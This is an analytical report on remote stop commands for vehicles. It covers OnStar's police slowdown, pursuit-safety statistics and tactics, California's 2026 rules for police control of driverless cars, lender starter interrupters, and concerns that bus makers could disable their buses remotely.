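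Lack of familiarity may also have limited use of the slowdown feature. In Beloit, the dispatcher who took OnStar's call had not known that the company could slow a car. GM said in 2013 that use was growing as police and dispatchers learned about the service.

All these figures come from GM or from articles that promote the service, and they have no comparison group. They count slowdowns that helped to stop a thief, but not failed attempts or injuries. Police also request a slowdown only when conditions look suitable, so the chases it ends may already have been less dangerous than average. News reports add another bias, because a failed signal is less likely to be reported than a dramatic capture.

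A record of no deaths in the first 250 uses would have suggested, but not established, that the slowdown saves lives. When GM presented the service in 2008, it used an official estimate of about 300 deaths in 30,000 police chases a year, or one death per 100 chases. If deaths occurred independently at that rate, 250 ordinary chases would cause 2.5 deaths on average, with about an 8% chance of none. GM did not publish enough detail to show whether anyone died in those 250 uses.

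Researchers could compare police chases of stolen GM cars with active OnStar subscriptions to chases of those with lapsed ones, matching the cars by model and police district. Thieves usually don't know whether a car's subscription is active. To avoid reproducing the bias in GM's figures, the study would have to count every chase of a car with an active subscription, including those where police never requested a slowdown or the signal failed.

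### When the signal cannot help

The slowdown works only on certain GM cars from the 2009 model year onwards. It needs mobile coverage, a GPS signal, a working electrical system and a paid plan. Chevrolet's *Stolen Vehicle Assistance* lists two OnStar plans that include the service, and the cheaper one costs $19.99 a month, according to GMC. A thief with a jammer can block the signal, and one who knows the car may disconnect the equipment.

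Someone also has to know that the car is stolen, which is a safeguard against stopping an innocent owner. In Wisconsin's Fox Valley on 5 July 2026, police began chasing an SUV for speeding and reckless driving. They lost it, found it again and then called off the second chase because the driving was too dangerous. They could use OnStar only afterwards, once they had learned that the SUV was stolen. Raflik (2026), in *Law enforcement team with On Star to bring high speed pursuit*, reports that OnStar disabled it during a third chase, about an hour after the first began. By then, the driver had driven towards two officers. The safeguard therefore delayed the stop during some of the most dangerous driving.

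### The objections of 2007

GM announced the system in October 2007, a year before it went into service. In *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) agreed that the police should be able to disable a car if they could do it safely, but questioned whether criminals could be kept from gaining the same power. His readers also worried that the system might stop the wrong car or stop a car in a dangerous place, that it could be jammed, and that police might use it against speeding drivers.

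GM's safeguards protect fairly well against stopping the wrong car. An operator who selects the wrong vehicle should notice the mistake when the officer sees no flashing lights. None of the cases described here involved a mistaken stop, but GM publishes no error rate. One reader suggested also comparing the GPS positions of the police car and the target before allowing the command. A system for driverless cars could run this check automatically if a person or another vehicle were close enough to confirm the target.

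The car may still stop somewhere dangerous. Readers imagined one losing power on railway tracks, on a snowy mountain road or in front of a lorry. In the reported cases, police have avoided such places by watching the road first, but an officer's approval does not guarantee a clean stop, since the Camaro ended up in the bushes.

These cases provide little evidence about hacking, because an attacker who tested the command on an empty road, or found a weakness and kept it secret, would not appear in stories about recovered cars. A single flaw in OnStar's own systems could also expose many cars at once, and having an officer watch the car would not prevent this common-cause failure. The harm would be greatest if an attacker slowed thousands of cars during rush hour.

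Opting out gives owners only partial protection. Schneier's readers asked whether an opted-out car would reject the signal or OnStar would just not send it. Under GM's procedure, OnStar checks the owner's choice before acting, and owners can change that choice by telephone. This suggests that the opt-out depends at least partly on OnStar's records, which an intruder or a dishonest employee might bypass. A physical disconnect inside the car would be harder to defeat remotely, but a thief could use it too.

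In the reported cases, police used the slowdown on cars they were treating as stolen. There is stronger evidence of misuse of the data that make the service possible than of police overreach. *GM Allegedly Spied On Drivers, Now It's Paying Out $220M* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that GM agreed in 2026 to pay $220 million to 36 American states over allegations that it had collected and sold driving and location data through OnStar without proper consent.

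GM has also extended remote disabling beyond police theft cases with Drive Block, which lets a company's fleet manager disable a vehicle directly from the fleet software to prevent unauthorised use. Not every stop command GM sells therefore has the safeguards of Stolen Vehicle Slowdown, in which an officer watches the road and an adviser checks the car.

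## Police pursuits, and stopping a car that has no driver

In most police chases, nobody can slow the car remotely, so officers have to force it to stop, follow it until the driver gives up or crashes, or let it go. The case for a remote stop depends on how much harm these methods do, and the records of that harm are poor.

### Counting the deaths

The official US figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) database of fatal road crashes. Public Health Post's *Police Chases Gone Wrong* reports that Andrew Hendrix and colleagues found nearly 5,500 pursuit crashes in that database from 2009 to 2023, which killed 6,400 people, or about 430 a year. For 1994 to 2002, Rivara and Mack found 3,146 deaths, or about 350 a year, and 1,088 of the dead (35%) were outside the fleeing vehicle. Both averages are higher than the 300 deaths a year that GM quoted when it presented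 its slowdown.

Nobody knows how many chases there are, so the increase does not show that they have become more dangerous. Most states did not gather statistics on pursuits, according to *A review of police pursuit fatalities in the United States from 1982-2004* (2007). A report published by Washington State's Office of Financial Management recommends creating a statewide pursuit database.

Newspapers' own counts of pursuit deaths differ from the official ones partly because they draw on different records. The federal database relies on police crash reports, so a death will be missing from its pursuit total if an officer drops back moments before the crash and does not record a pursuit. Reporters can find such deaths in lawsuits and local news, but they also need police records, and some local governments refused to give the San Francisco Chronicle key data or said they did not track it.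 Both kinds of count are therefore probably too low. In the Chronicle's data, Black people die in pursuits at four times the rate of white people, and Latinos at 1.5 times the rate.

### Forcing a car to stop

The best-known way to force a car to stop is the pursuit intervention technique, or PIT, which some agencies call the precision immobilization technique. An officer draws level with the fleeing car's rear wheels, matches its speed and steers gently into its side. The rear tyres lose their grip and the car spins, often stalling, and neither the driver nor the officer controls where it goes.

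The danger rises steeply with speed. The table compares how far a car slides after a PIT with how far it coasts after a remote slowdown. The spinning car is assumed to lose 7 m/s every second, as in hard braking, and the coasting car 0.5 to 1 m/s.

| Speed at the start | Slide after a PIT | Coast after a remote slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 17 m | 120–240 m |
| 60 mph | 51 m | 360–720 m |
| 85 mph | 103 m | 720–1,440 m |
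| 100 mph | 143 m | 1,000–2,000 m |

A car that slides 17 metres can stop inside a large empty junction. At 100 mph it has eight times as much energy, and during a 143-metre slide it may cross the opposite lanes, hit a tree or roll over when its tyres catch a kerb. Somebody is steering the coasting car, although it travels much further.

Georgia's state troopers face few limits on the technique and sometimes use it at over 100 mph, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia State Patrol tactic meant to end chases leads to death* (2024). The newspaper links their use of it to 19 deaths and hundreds of injuries over five years. During a January 2023 chase, a training officer told a cadet to hold off because he wanted "a little more speed before we try to PIT this thing".

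Bliss's *Police tactical intervention a deadly risk on roads* cites a Washington Post investigation that attributed 30 deaths since 2016 to the PIT maneuver. If one state agency accounts for 19 deaths, either its troopers use the maneuver far more dangerously than most or the Post missed many cases, though the two counts may cover different years. Neither count comes with the number of times police used the maneuver, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk of a single PIT, either overall or at a given speed.

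Tyre-deflation strips are gentler. An officer ahead of the chase pulls a strip of hollow spikes across the road, and the spikes let the air out of the tyres over several seconds. The car slows and becomes hard to steer, but the driver can keep going on the rims for a while. Limited evidence suggests that strips reduce the risk of a collision, but officers can use them only when they know the car's route and have time to get ahead of it, and those chases may be safer even without strips. An officer at the roadside can also be hit, and a driver who sees the strip may swerve, as the one in Fresno County did.

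Police can also box a car in by surrounding it with patrol cars that slow down together. This works best when the car is slow or has not yet started to flee, because a determined driver can ram his way out. Grappling nets need only one police car. A frame on its front bumper lowers a net into the path of the fleeing car's rear wheel, which winds in the net until the wheel jams. A strap can keep the two cars connected so the officer can brake both. To use the net, the officer has to drive almost bumper to bumper at the speed of the chase.

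An electromagnetic stopper is the closest of these tools to a remote slowdown. It directs a strong radio pulse at the car, inducing currents in the wiring that disrupt the engine's electronics until the engine cuts out. It needs no subscription or cooperation from the manufacturer, but the pulse cannot target a single circuit, so it may also disable the power steering or affect another vehicle nearby. Cars also differ in how well they resist the pulse. There seems to be little published evidence on injuries from boxing in, nets or electromagnetic stoppers, so it is too early to call any of them safer than a PIT.

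Police policies differ on when officers may use these tools. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Vehicular Pursuits* (2023), a guide for police chiefs, recommends tyre-deflation devices, calls the PIT controversial and lists tactics that agencies should prohibit. Stanford Law School's *Model Use of Force Policy* (2022) also prohibits certain interventions, and it allows a pursuit only if it serves a significant law enforcement objective and officers have considered the risks.

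The Stanford Center for Racial Justice notes that, under U.S. Supreme Court rulings, police interventions that influence a fleeing person's driving can count as force or as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. A slowdown that police request would probably fall under the same rules, even though no officer touches the car.

### Letting the car go

The Police Executive Research Forum's main advice is to chase less often. Its director, Chuck Wexler, said, "You can get a suspect another day, but you can't get a life back." The Forum recommends starting a pursuit only when a violent crime has already occurred and there is an immediate risk that the suspect will commit another (Roebuck, *PERF report recommends limiting police pursuits to violent crimes*). NHTSA and the Justice Department's community policing office asked the Forum to write the guide because no national standards existed. The Forum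 reviewed the research and the policies of nearly 50 agencies, convened a working group of 12 police leaders and experts that met 11 times between 2020 and 2022, and made 65 recommendations (Police Executive Research Forum, 2023).

This is expert advice, not an experimental result, but some police leaders had reached a similar view on their own. After a chase reached 90 mph on a two-lane road, John Urquhart, then sheriff of King County, Washington, barred his deputies from pursuing people suspected of some property crimes, the San Francisco Chronicle reports.

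Under such a policy, officers of the Henrico Police Division in Virginia let a fleeing driver go 71 times in 2020 because the case did not meet the criteria for a chase. They pursued about 46 others, so they did not chase roughly six in ten fleeing drivers. Officers or their supervisors called off 17 of the pursuits (37%), seven drivers stopped voluntarily, and ten pursuits (22%) ended in a crash.

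Public Health Post reports that 40% of pursuits nationwide lead to crashes that cause injuries or deaths. Henrico's policy may partly explain why its figure is lower, but with so few pursuits, chance alone could put a county's crash rate between about 12% and 36% in a given year. Henrico's figures also leave out what the 71 drivers did after the police let them go. A driver may slow down once nobody is behind him, or he may already be driving too fast to avoid a crash at the next junction.

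A GPS tag lets police back off without losing the car. A launcher on the patrol car fires a small adhesive tracker at the fleeing vehicle, and officers follow its position on a map and arrest the driver when he parks. According to StarChase's *2023 PERF Report*, the Police Executive Research Forum recommends that agencies explore such technology, which can shorten or avoid a pursuit. An agency that adopts it should train officers before they use it and have them fire the tag as early as possible. StarChase sells the tags, so it has an interest in publicising this advice.

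A police force could test the tags by fitting launchers to a randomly chosen half of its patrol cars. It would then compare injuries in all the chases that each half started, including those in which the tag missed or fell off. Counting only successful tags would make the technology look better than it is, because a tag is more likely to stick when the officer is close behind a car moving fairly steadily.

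### How a remote slowdown compares

Unlike a PIT, a remote slowdown lets the driver keep steering, and no officer has to touch the car or stand at the roadside ahead of the chase. The GPS tag has most of these advantages and does not leave a slow car in a traffic lane, but it does not stop the driver.

A remote slowdown can take much longer than a typical pursuit. The Illinois Law Enforcement Training and Standards Board's *Pursuit Driving Report* gives an average distance of 3.4 miles for the state's pursuits and an average speed of 85.4 mph for the fleeing vehicle. At that speed, 3.4 miles takes about two and a half minutes, or somewhat longer if officers tend to report the highest speed. The slowdown in Beloit took eight minutes. A remote slowdown therefore helps mainly when the police know that a car is stolen before its driver sees them.

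Comparing injury rates directly would be misleading, because police choose favourable moments for a slowdown but may use a PIT after several minutes of dangerous driving, when they think the driver is about to kill someone. Even if both methods were equally safe, the PIT would have the worse record. Calling off a chase would look safer than it is, because officers are more willing to let a driver go if his offence is minor.

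The benefit of a slowdown also depends on what police would otherwise do. Under the Forum's two conditions, officers would not normally chase someone who had only stolen a car. If they follow that advice, the alternative to a slowdown is letting the thief go, which may involve no high-speed driving. The slowdown then recovers a car and perhaps leads to an arrest, but adds a small risk on the road. It is most likely to save lives where police would otherwise chase every stolen car, or where the driver is already endangering others.

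### The traffic break on Interstate 280

Most of these methods are poorly suited to a driverless car that is behaving dangerously. Calling off the chase works only if the driver slows down when the police leave, which there is no reason to expect of a faulty controller. A GPS tag adds little, since the company already knows where its car is. A PIT would endanger passengers who have no control over the driving. Officers can still block the road, and on 6 November 2026 they did so near San Francisco.

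Highway patrol officers were holding back northbound traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared, a routine procedure called a traffic break. A driverless Waymo reached the line of cars near John Daly Boulevard and began trying to get around it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edges towards a gap beside the patrol cars and pauses, and a cruiser then swerves into the gap. The Waymo stopped trying to pass and stayed behind with the other traffic. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that several officers used their vehicles to block it and that it was unclear whether anyone was inside. The highway patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

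The officers were able to stop the car without special equipment only because its software detected the cruiser and avoided a collision. If that part of the software had been faulty, the car might have driven into the cruiser. Blocking can therefore stop a car that has misinterpreted a situation, but it is dangerous when the car no longer detects obstacles.

An officer on foot in Phoenix relied on the same ability two weeks later. Police had closed a junction after a crash that seriously injured two people, and a Waymo without passengers had stopped beside a patrol car. According to the company's account in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, an officer strung police tape from a pole to the patrol car, the tape fell and the Waymo inched forward. The officer stepped in front of it and signalled for it to stop, which it did. He then contacted Waymo's support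 staff, and the car backed up and left by another route. The station, however, says that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the junction.

### The freeway restriction

On 11 November, five days after the traffic break, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, mainly because of a series of incidents at construction zones. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymos had driven into a construction zone on 5 November and that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the recent construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

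Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June because they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, and returned to the freeways in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and these corrections. The DMV will review the new restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

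In May, a passenger named Elliot Slade described such a failure. He and his fiancée were travelling home from San Mateo when their Waymo accelerated down a closed construction lane for about 20 seconds, with police behind it. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he says that the car was going 70 mph and that nobody from the company was picking up. At that speed, a car covers about 600 metres in 20 seconds. The couple heard from a Waymo representative only after the car had left the highway and pulled over in a residential area.

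The DMV's order is a kind of remote stop that applies to a whole fleet, but only on freeways. It came six days after the first November incident, far too late to help anyone in a moving car, but it could prevent the next freeway trip. The DMV did not have to take the whole fleet off the road, because rules it adopted in April let it restrict where a company's cars may go, how fast they may drive, how many may operate and in what weather. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, and these can continue on other streets.

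The restriction also avoids the usual danger of a stop command, because no car has to stop in a traffic lane. It may move some trips onto city streets, where speeds are lower but there are more pedestrians. The company can challenge such an order, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request.

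### What police can order a driverless car to do

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could pull it over and tell the company, but they could not ticket it, because state law allowed traffic tickets only for an actual driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 gives officers more authority.

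The law, as published by FindLaw, requires every company with driverless cars on public roads to run a dedicated telephone line for police, firefighters and other emergency officials. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car also needs a two-way voice link so that a responder standing beside it can reach an operator within 30 seconds. If a car has an override that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access and train them to use it.

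Heavy trucks are largely exempt from the requirements for a voice link and access to the override, although the DMV may write separate rules for them. Responders therefore have fewer guaranteed ways to control the driverless vehicles that can do the most damage.

Officials can also clear an area by sending an emergency geofencing message, which specifies a location and how long cars must avoid it. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its definition of such an area after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the law. The revised wording clarifies that the company must "issue direction to its fleet". The department's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), goes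 further and states that cars inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit after a violation.

The time limits apply to people at the company, not to the car. They have 30 seconds to answer the call, and the officer must still explain which car he means and what it is doing. A car at 70 mph travels about 940 metres in those 30 seconds. Geofencing also needs preparation, and a company has up to 30 business days to give an official the information he needs to start sending messages. At the traffic break on Interstate 280, a telephone call would probably have taken longer than moving the cruiser.

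The law also does not specify how the operator must immobilise the car. A company could comply by using a relay that cuts propulsion, or by sending the driving software a request to park. The DMV's regulations require companies to monitor the communication link over a redundant network and to describe what happens if it fails. Companies must also certify that the cars meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. None of these provisions requires a way to stop the car that works without machine-learned software.

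If a driverless car breaks a traffic law in California, an officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. During a traffic stop, the officer tells the remote operator about the notice and leaves it with the car's registration papers. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

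The notice carries no fine. An earlier version of the law would have allowed tickets, and the Teamsters union complained that companies would get a "courtesy note" where a human driver gets an expensive ticket. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, thinks the distinction matters less than it seems, because a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company. The important thing, he says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, is what happens as a result. The DMV could use the notices as evidence for a restriction, but they cannot stop a car that is driving towards a road crew.

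Texas and Arizona let officers cite the registered owner of a car that has no driver. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas will also require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan. Officers can use a plan to find out whom to call and how to move the car, while a citation, as in California, comes only after the violation.

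Federal regulators have pressed the companies without giving police any new power. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The agency classed this as a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. It called on the companies to concentrate resources on the problem and present solutions at meetings that month. The letter contains no technical requirement for a remote stop, but NHTSA warned that it would keep using its enforcement powers.

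### A stop command in the patrol car

In California, an officer who wants to stop a moving driverless car must either call the company's operator or block the car's path himself. A direct command, sent by radio from the patrol car, would save him the call. It would also work when the operators were overwhelmed, as Waymo's were during the San Francisco blackout. The officer can see the road directly, whereas the operator sees it mostly through the sensors of a car that may be faulty. A radio command would also be safer for the officer than swerving in front of the car or standing in its way.

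Some operators are better prepared than others. After investigating the companies' remote staff, Senator Edward Markey (2026) reported that their policies, standards and qualifications "vary widely". An operator may also hesitate to stop a car because, unlike a police officer, they work for a company that loses money and attracts bad publicity when its cars block traffic.

On the other hand, the operator can check things the officer doesn't know, such as where the car is about to go, whether it has passengers and whether it has already detected the hazard. She may be able to send it to the hard shoulder, while a simple radio command would leave it in its lane. She also protects passengers from misuse of the stop command. A direct command would let an officer stop any robotaxi to question the person inside, without explaining himself to anyone at the time. Criminals who obtained the device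 could strand a passenger on an empty road.

Part of this choice comes down to whether the time saved is worth the extra mistakes. Let r be the expected harm per second while a faulty car keeps driving, and T the number of seconds that a direct command saves. Let n be the number of wrongful stops, which an operator would have refused, for every justified one. S is again the expected harm of a stop. The direct command does less harm overall when:

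rT > nS

Suppose a faulty car on a motorway causes an average of 0.0005 serious injuries per second (an invented figure) and the direct command stops it 30 seconds sooner. Each justified stop then prevents an average of 0.015 serious injuries. If S is 0.02, the earlier invented value for a stop in a motorway lane, the command is worthwhile with up to three wrongful stops for every four justified ones. On a quiet street, where S was only 0.001, it would be worthwhile with up to three wrongful stops for every two justified ones, even if a faulty car there did a tenth as much harm per second.

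These numbers support giving officers a direct command on slow streets before motorways. But 30 seconds matter most on motorways, so a ban on direct commands there would be hard to defend if officers rarely made mistakes. A pilot could measure n by giving officers a button that only records the time and the car, while the real request still goes through the operator. Reviewers could later check whether each stop would have been justified.

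The command could make the car slow down, switch on its hazard lights and immediately call the operator, rather than cut propulsion. The operator would then decide where the car should stop. The flashing lights would confirm that the officer had chosen the right car, as in OnStar's procedure. If the car did not slow down, the operator could still cut propulsion with a separate command. This would preserve most of the time savings for the officer and leave the more dangerous decision to someone who can see the car's route.

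Giving police a transmitter that slows robotaxis would not solve the problem of stolen devices. Thousands of patrol cars would carry the transmitter, and if they all used the same code, a thief who extracted it from one could slow every robotaxi within range. Each transmitter would need its own key that the robotaxi companies could cancel, and each robotaxi would have to reject commands sent from far away. The companies would also need to record every command in a log that no police department could erase.

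## Starter interrupters and other stop commands held by lenders and makers

In about seven years, one American loan company disabled at least 7,500 cars by mistake, 30 times as many as OnStar slowed in its first five years of stopping thieves. These mistakes probably caused few crashes, because the company used starter interrupters, which keep a parked car from starting but don't affect a moving one. The interrupters worked, but the company sent the command to the wrong customers, which can happen with any remote stop, however reliable its hardware.

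### A relay in the starter circuit

When the driver of a petrol car turns the key, a small current closes a heavy switch that connects the battery to the starter motor, which spins the engine until it runs on its own. A starter interrupter is a relay in the wire that carries the small current, together with a mobile-network receiver and often a GPS unit. When the lender sends the command, the relay opens and turning the key doesn't start the engine. A running engine doesn't need the starter, so a command that arrives during a journey has no effect until the driver switches off. OnStar's Remote Ignition Block also prevents a restart without stopping a running engine.

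A starter interrupter's relay is better designed with contacts that stay closed until a command opens them, so that a dead receiver leaves the car usable. If the contacts instead stay open until a signal closes them, a broken wire strands the driver. A factory emergency stop needs that second design, but a lender loses little if a car starts when it shouldn't.

Small dealers and finance companies that served people with poor credit were already adopting starter interrupters in 2003. The head of one manufacturer told CNN/Money (2003) that the devices had led customers to give car payments a higher priority, close to that of household gas and phone bills. *No Go*, an undated article in a University of North Carolina law journal, puts the number of cars fitted with them at about two million.

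### What can still go wrong at a standstill

Disabling a parked car does little harm unless the driver urgently needs to leave. In *Starter Cut-off Devices Keep Car Payments Coming But Scare Consumers*, legal services attorney Rob Swearingen describes a client whose car stalled in an intersection with a child in the car. The interrupter had not caused the stall, but it kept her from restarting the car, so she had to roll it to the side of the road. Cars that switch off their engines at red lights could get stuck in the same way unless the interrupter allows automatic restarts.

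Mary Bolender needed to take her child to hospital during an asthma attack, but her car would not start because her lender had disabled it, according to Jalopnik's *Auto Lenders Are Risking People's Lives With Remote Shut Down Devices*. The trade magazine Auto Dealer Today dismisses such worries as old and tired, and writes that creditors usually disable cars in the early hours, when the customer is probably asleep. That timing avoids stranding people at work, but it also leaves them without a car when buses have stopped running and neighbours are in bed.

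Such emergencies are rare for any one household but not across thousands of cars. Suppose a household urgently needs its car once every two years and a disabled car stays disabled for two days (both figures are invented). If cars were disabled 7,500 times, about 20 emergencies would occur while the household's car was disabled, though an ambulance would answer some of them.

Accounts differ on whether an interrupter has ever stopped a moving car. WGBH (2014) reports that one woman claimed her lender shut down her car while she was driving. Atta Krah (2023), in the Iowa Law Review, describes what appears to be Bolender's case as a shutdown on the way to the emergency room, whereas Jalopnik describes a car that would not start. Manufacturers told CBS News' *Seen At 11* that their devices never shut off a running car, and Auto Dealer Today says it knows of no verified case in which a creditor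 used one that way.

The wiring could explain some of this disagreement. A relay in the starter wire cannot stop a running engine, but one mistakenly installed in the ignition or fuel-pump wire can. A loose joint can also stop the engine, without any command from the lender. Nevada therefore requires installers to hold a professional certificate and keep records of each installation for at least three years, as Counsel Stack's *Nevada § 598.9716* sets out. Manufacturers must label every device with a unique identifier. If a car's engine stops on the road, an investigator can use these records to find out who wired the device and which instructions they had.

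### 7,500 cars disabled by mistake

USASF Servicing collected payments on loans from a chain of used-car dealerships in the American Southeast. Its procedure was to sound warning beeps in the car for the first four days after a missed payment and disable the car once the payment was five days late, unless the customer had promised to pay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued the company in August 2023 for breaking its own rules.

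According to the CFPB's complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), USASF wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times from 2016 onwards, or about three times a day. In at least 5,200 of these cases, the customer was not in default or had promised to pay. In at least 1,500 other cases, USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car. It also sounded more than 71,000 false warnings. USASF admitted these errors to the CFPB and blamed programming errors, communication failures between systems, and human error.

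The complaint does not give the number of justified disablings, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. But the 1,500 broken promises show why a remote stop needs a reliable way to cancel a command as well as to send one. A customer could persuade an employee to call off the command, but it went out anyway because the promise did not reach the system that sent it. USASF's repossessions had a similar fault. Until December 2021, the company had no automatic way to tell its repossession contractor that a customer had since paid, and at least 47 people lost their cars after making a payment that should have prevented the repossession.

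After the CFPB sued, USASF filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, so no trial tested the figures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found it liable in August 2024. In its final order, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2024), the court accepted an expert's estimate that a wrongful disabling typically caused $500 of harm, and awarded $3.76 million for all such cases. It awarded another $21.25 million for the false warnings, at $100 a day. Customers' relief totalled $32.6 million, including compensation for wrongful repossessions and refunds, with interest, that USASF owed on loan-protection cover. The court added a $10 million penalty. Customers may not receive the full amount, because USASF has closed and its other creditors also have claims on what is left.

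A car may not stay stopped even if the relay works. Oscar Fabela Jr. was up to date on his payments when his lender disabled his car outside a cinema. Law360's *Starter Interrupters Expose Lenders To SCRA Risks* reports that he and his date spent the rest of the evening finding a way around the device. Anyone who can reach the starter wire, including a thief, can do the same.

### A former colleague's password

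In February 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, began to complain that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. The manager first blamed mechanical failure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars*. Police later arrested Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old who had lost his job there. They said he had used the dealership's car-disabling web service against more than 100 customers, and charged him with felony breach of computer security. Carlton (2010) reports in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* that some owners missed work without pay and had to call tow trucks.

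The dealership had closed Ramos-Lopez's account when he left, but he allegedly used another employee's password to get into a database of 1,100 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that the trouble stopped only when the dealership reset its passwords. If the police account is right, one password was enough to disable any car in the database, and repeated commands did not become harder to send.

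### Notice and emergency starts in Nevada

Nevada regulates when a lender may send the command. Its statute, as published by FindLaw, requires the lender to wait at least 30 days after a missed payment, compared with five days under USASF's procedure, and to give the customer 48 hours' notice. The device must never turn off a running engine. In an emergency, the customer must be able to start a disabled car at least twice in each payment cycle and drive it freely for at least 24 hours each time. Nevada also treats disabling a car as a form of repossession, so the repossession rules apply even if the lender leaves the car where it is, and customers cannot waive any of these protections.

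Notice gives an innocent customer time to object, but objecting can achieve little. Many of USASF's customers heard false warnings for four days, and some got a promise from the lender that it then broke. The emergency start protects the customer better because it works even if the lender doesn't accept that it has made a mistake. It should also work without the lender's computers or a phone signal, for example through a button in the car, since a driver in an underground car park may have neither.

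The statute exempts carmakers and their affiliates when they finance their own vehicles. A maker usually needs no added relay because it already has a connection to the car's electronics. It may be able to use that connection to do much more than block the starter.

### Commands from the maker

In July 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, remotely disabled the accelerator of a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St Louis. The driver was a Wired journalist who had agreed to the test. The car slowed down in traffic on a stretch without a hard shoulder, much as in an OnStar slowdown, but no officer was watching the road behind. Fiat Chrysler, Jeep's owner, had not intended to give outsiders a stop command, but a flaw in the connected car let them disable the accelerator at motorway speed. The company recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days.

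Remote locks can also keep soldiers from using stolen machines. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. They hauled some to Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away, and found that the machines had been locked remotely. As with a financed car, the lock acted on stationary machines and endangered nobody. The thieves could still strip them for parts. But anyone who gained control of such a system during the harvest could stop farmers from using their own machines.

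Public transport companies worry that a bus's maker could stop it remotely. In summer 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. One was new and made by the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong can reach each of its buses over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extends to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter inferred from this that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it inoperable.

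Ruter does not report sending such a command. According to Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, Ruter also presented no evidence that Yutong had ever tried to control a bus. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely* notes that the cameras were not connected to the internet and that nobody could drive the buses remotely. One social media account went much further than these findings, claiming that Yutong could detonate its buses.

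Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company states that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not the control of the vehicle. Yutong may be describing its practice accurately, but its access might allow more than it does in practice. A demonstration on a bus in an empty yard could show whether remote control is possible. It should also test whether a command would stop a moving bus or only prevent the next start, because stopping a moving bus could injure passengers immediately.

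The test cannot show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the Dutch bus was older and could not receive updates over the air. Thubron reports that Jeppe Gaard of Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, told NBC News that any electric bus with online software can in principle be deactivated remotely. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) mentions a Danish review that found no documented security gap specific to China.

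### Cutting the connection

Ruter found that the Yutong bus has only one route to its critical functions, which makes the bus easy to isolate. Some commentators had presented removing the SIM card as an easy fix, but Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) write in *ITS Norway mener* that Ruter never demonstrated this and only suggested disconnecting the communication module that contains the card. Signals may also reach a modern vehicle through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a SIM built into a chip can be hard to find. Tjomsland works on Lion Cage, a Norwegian project on the subject, and further tests were due in autumn 2026.

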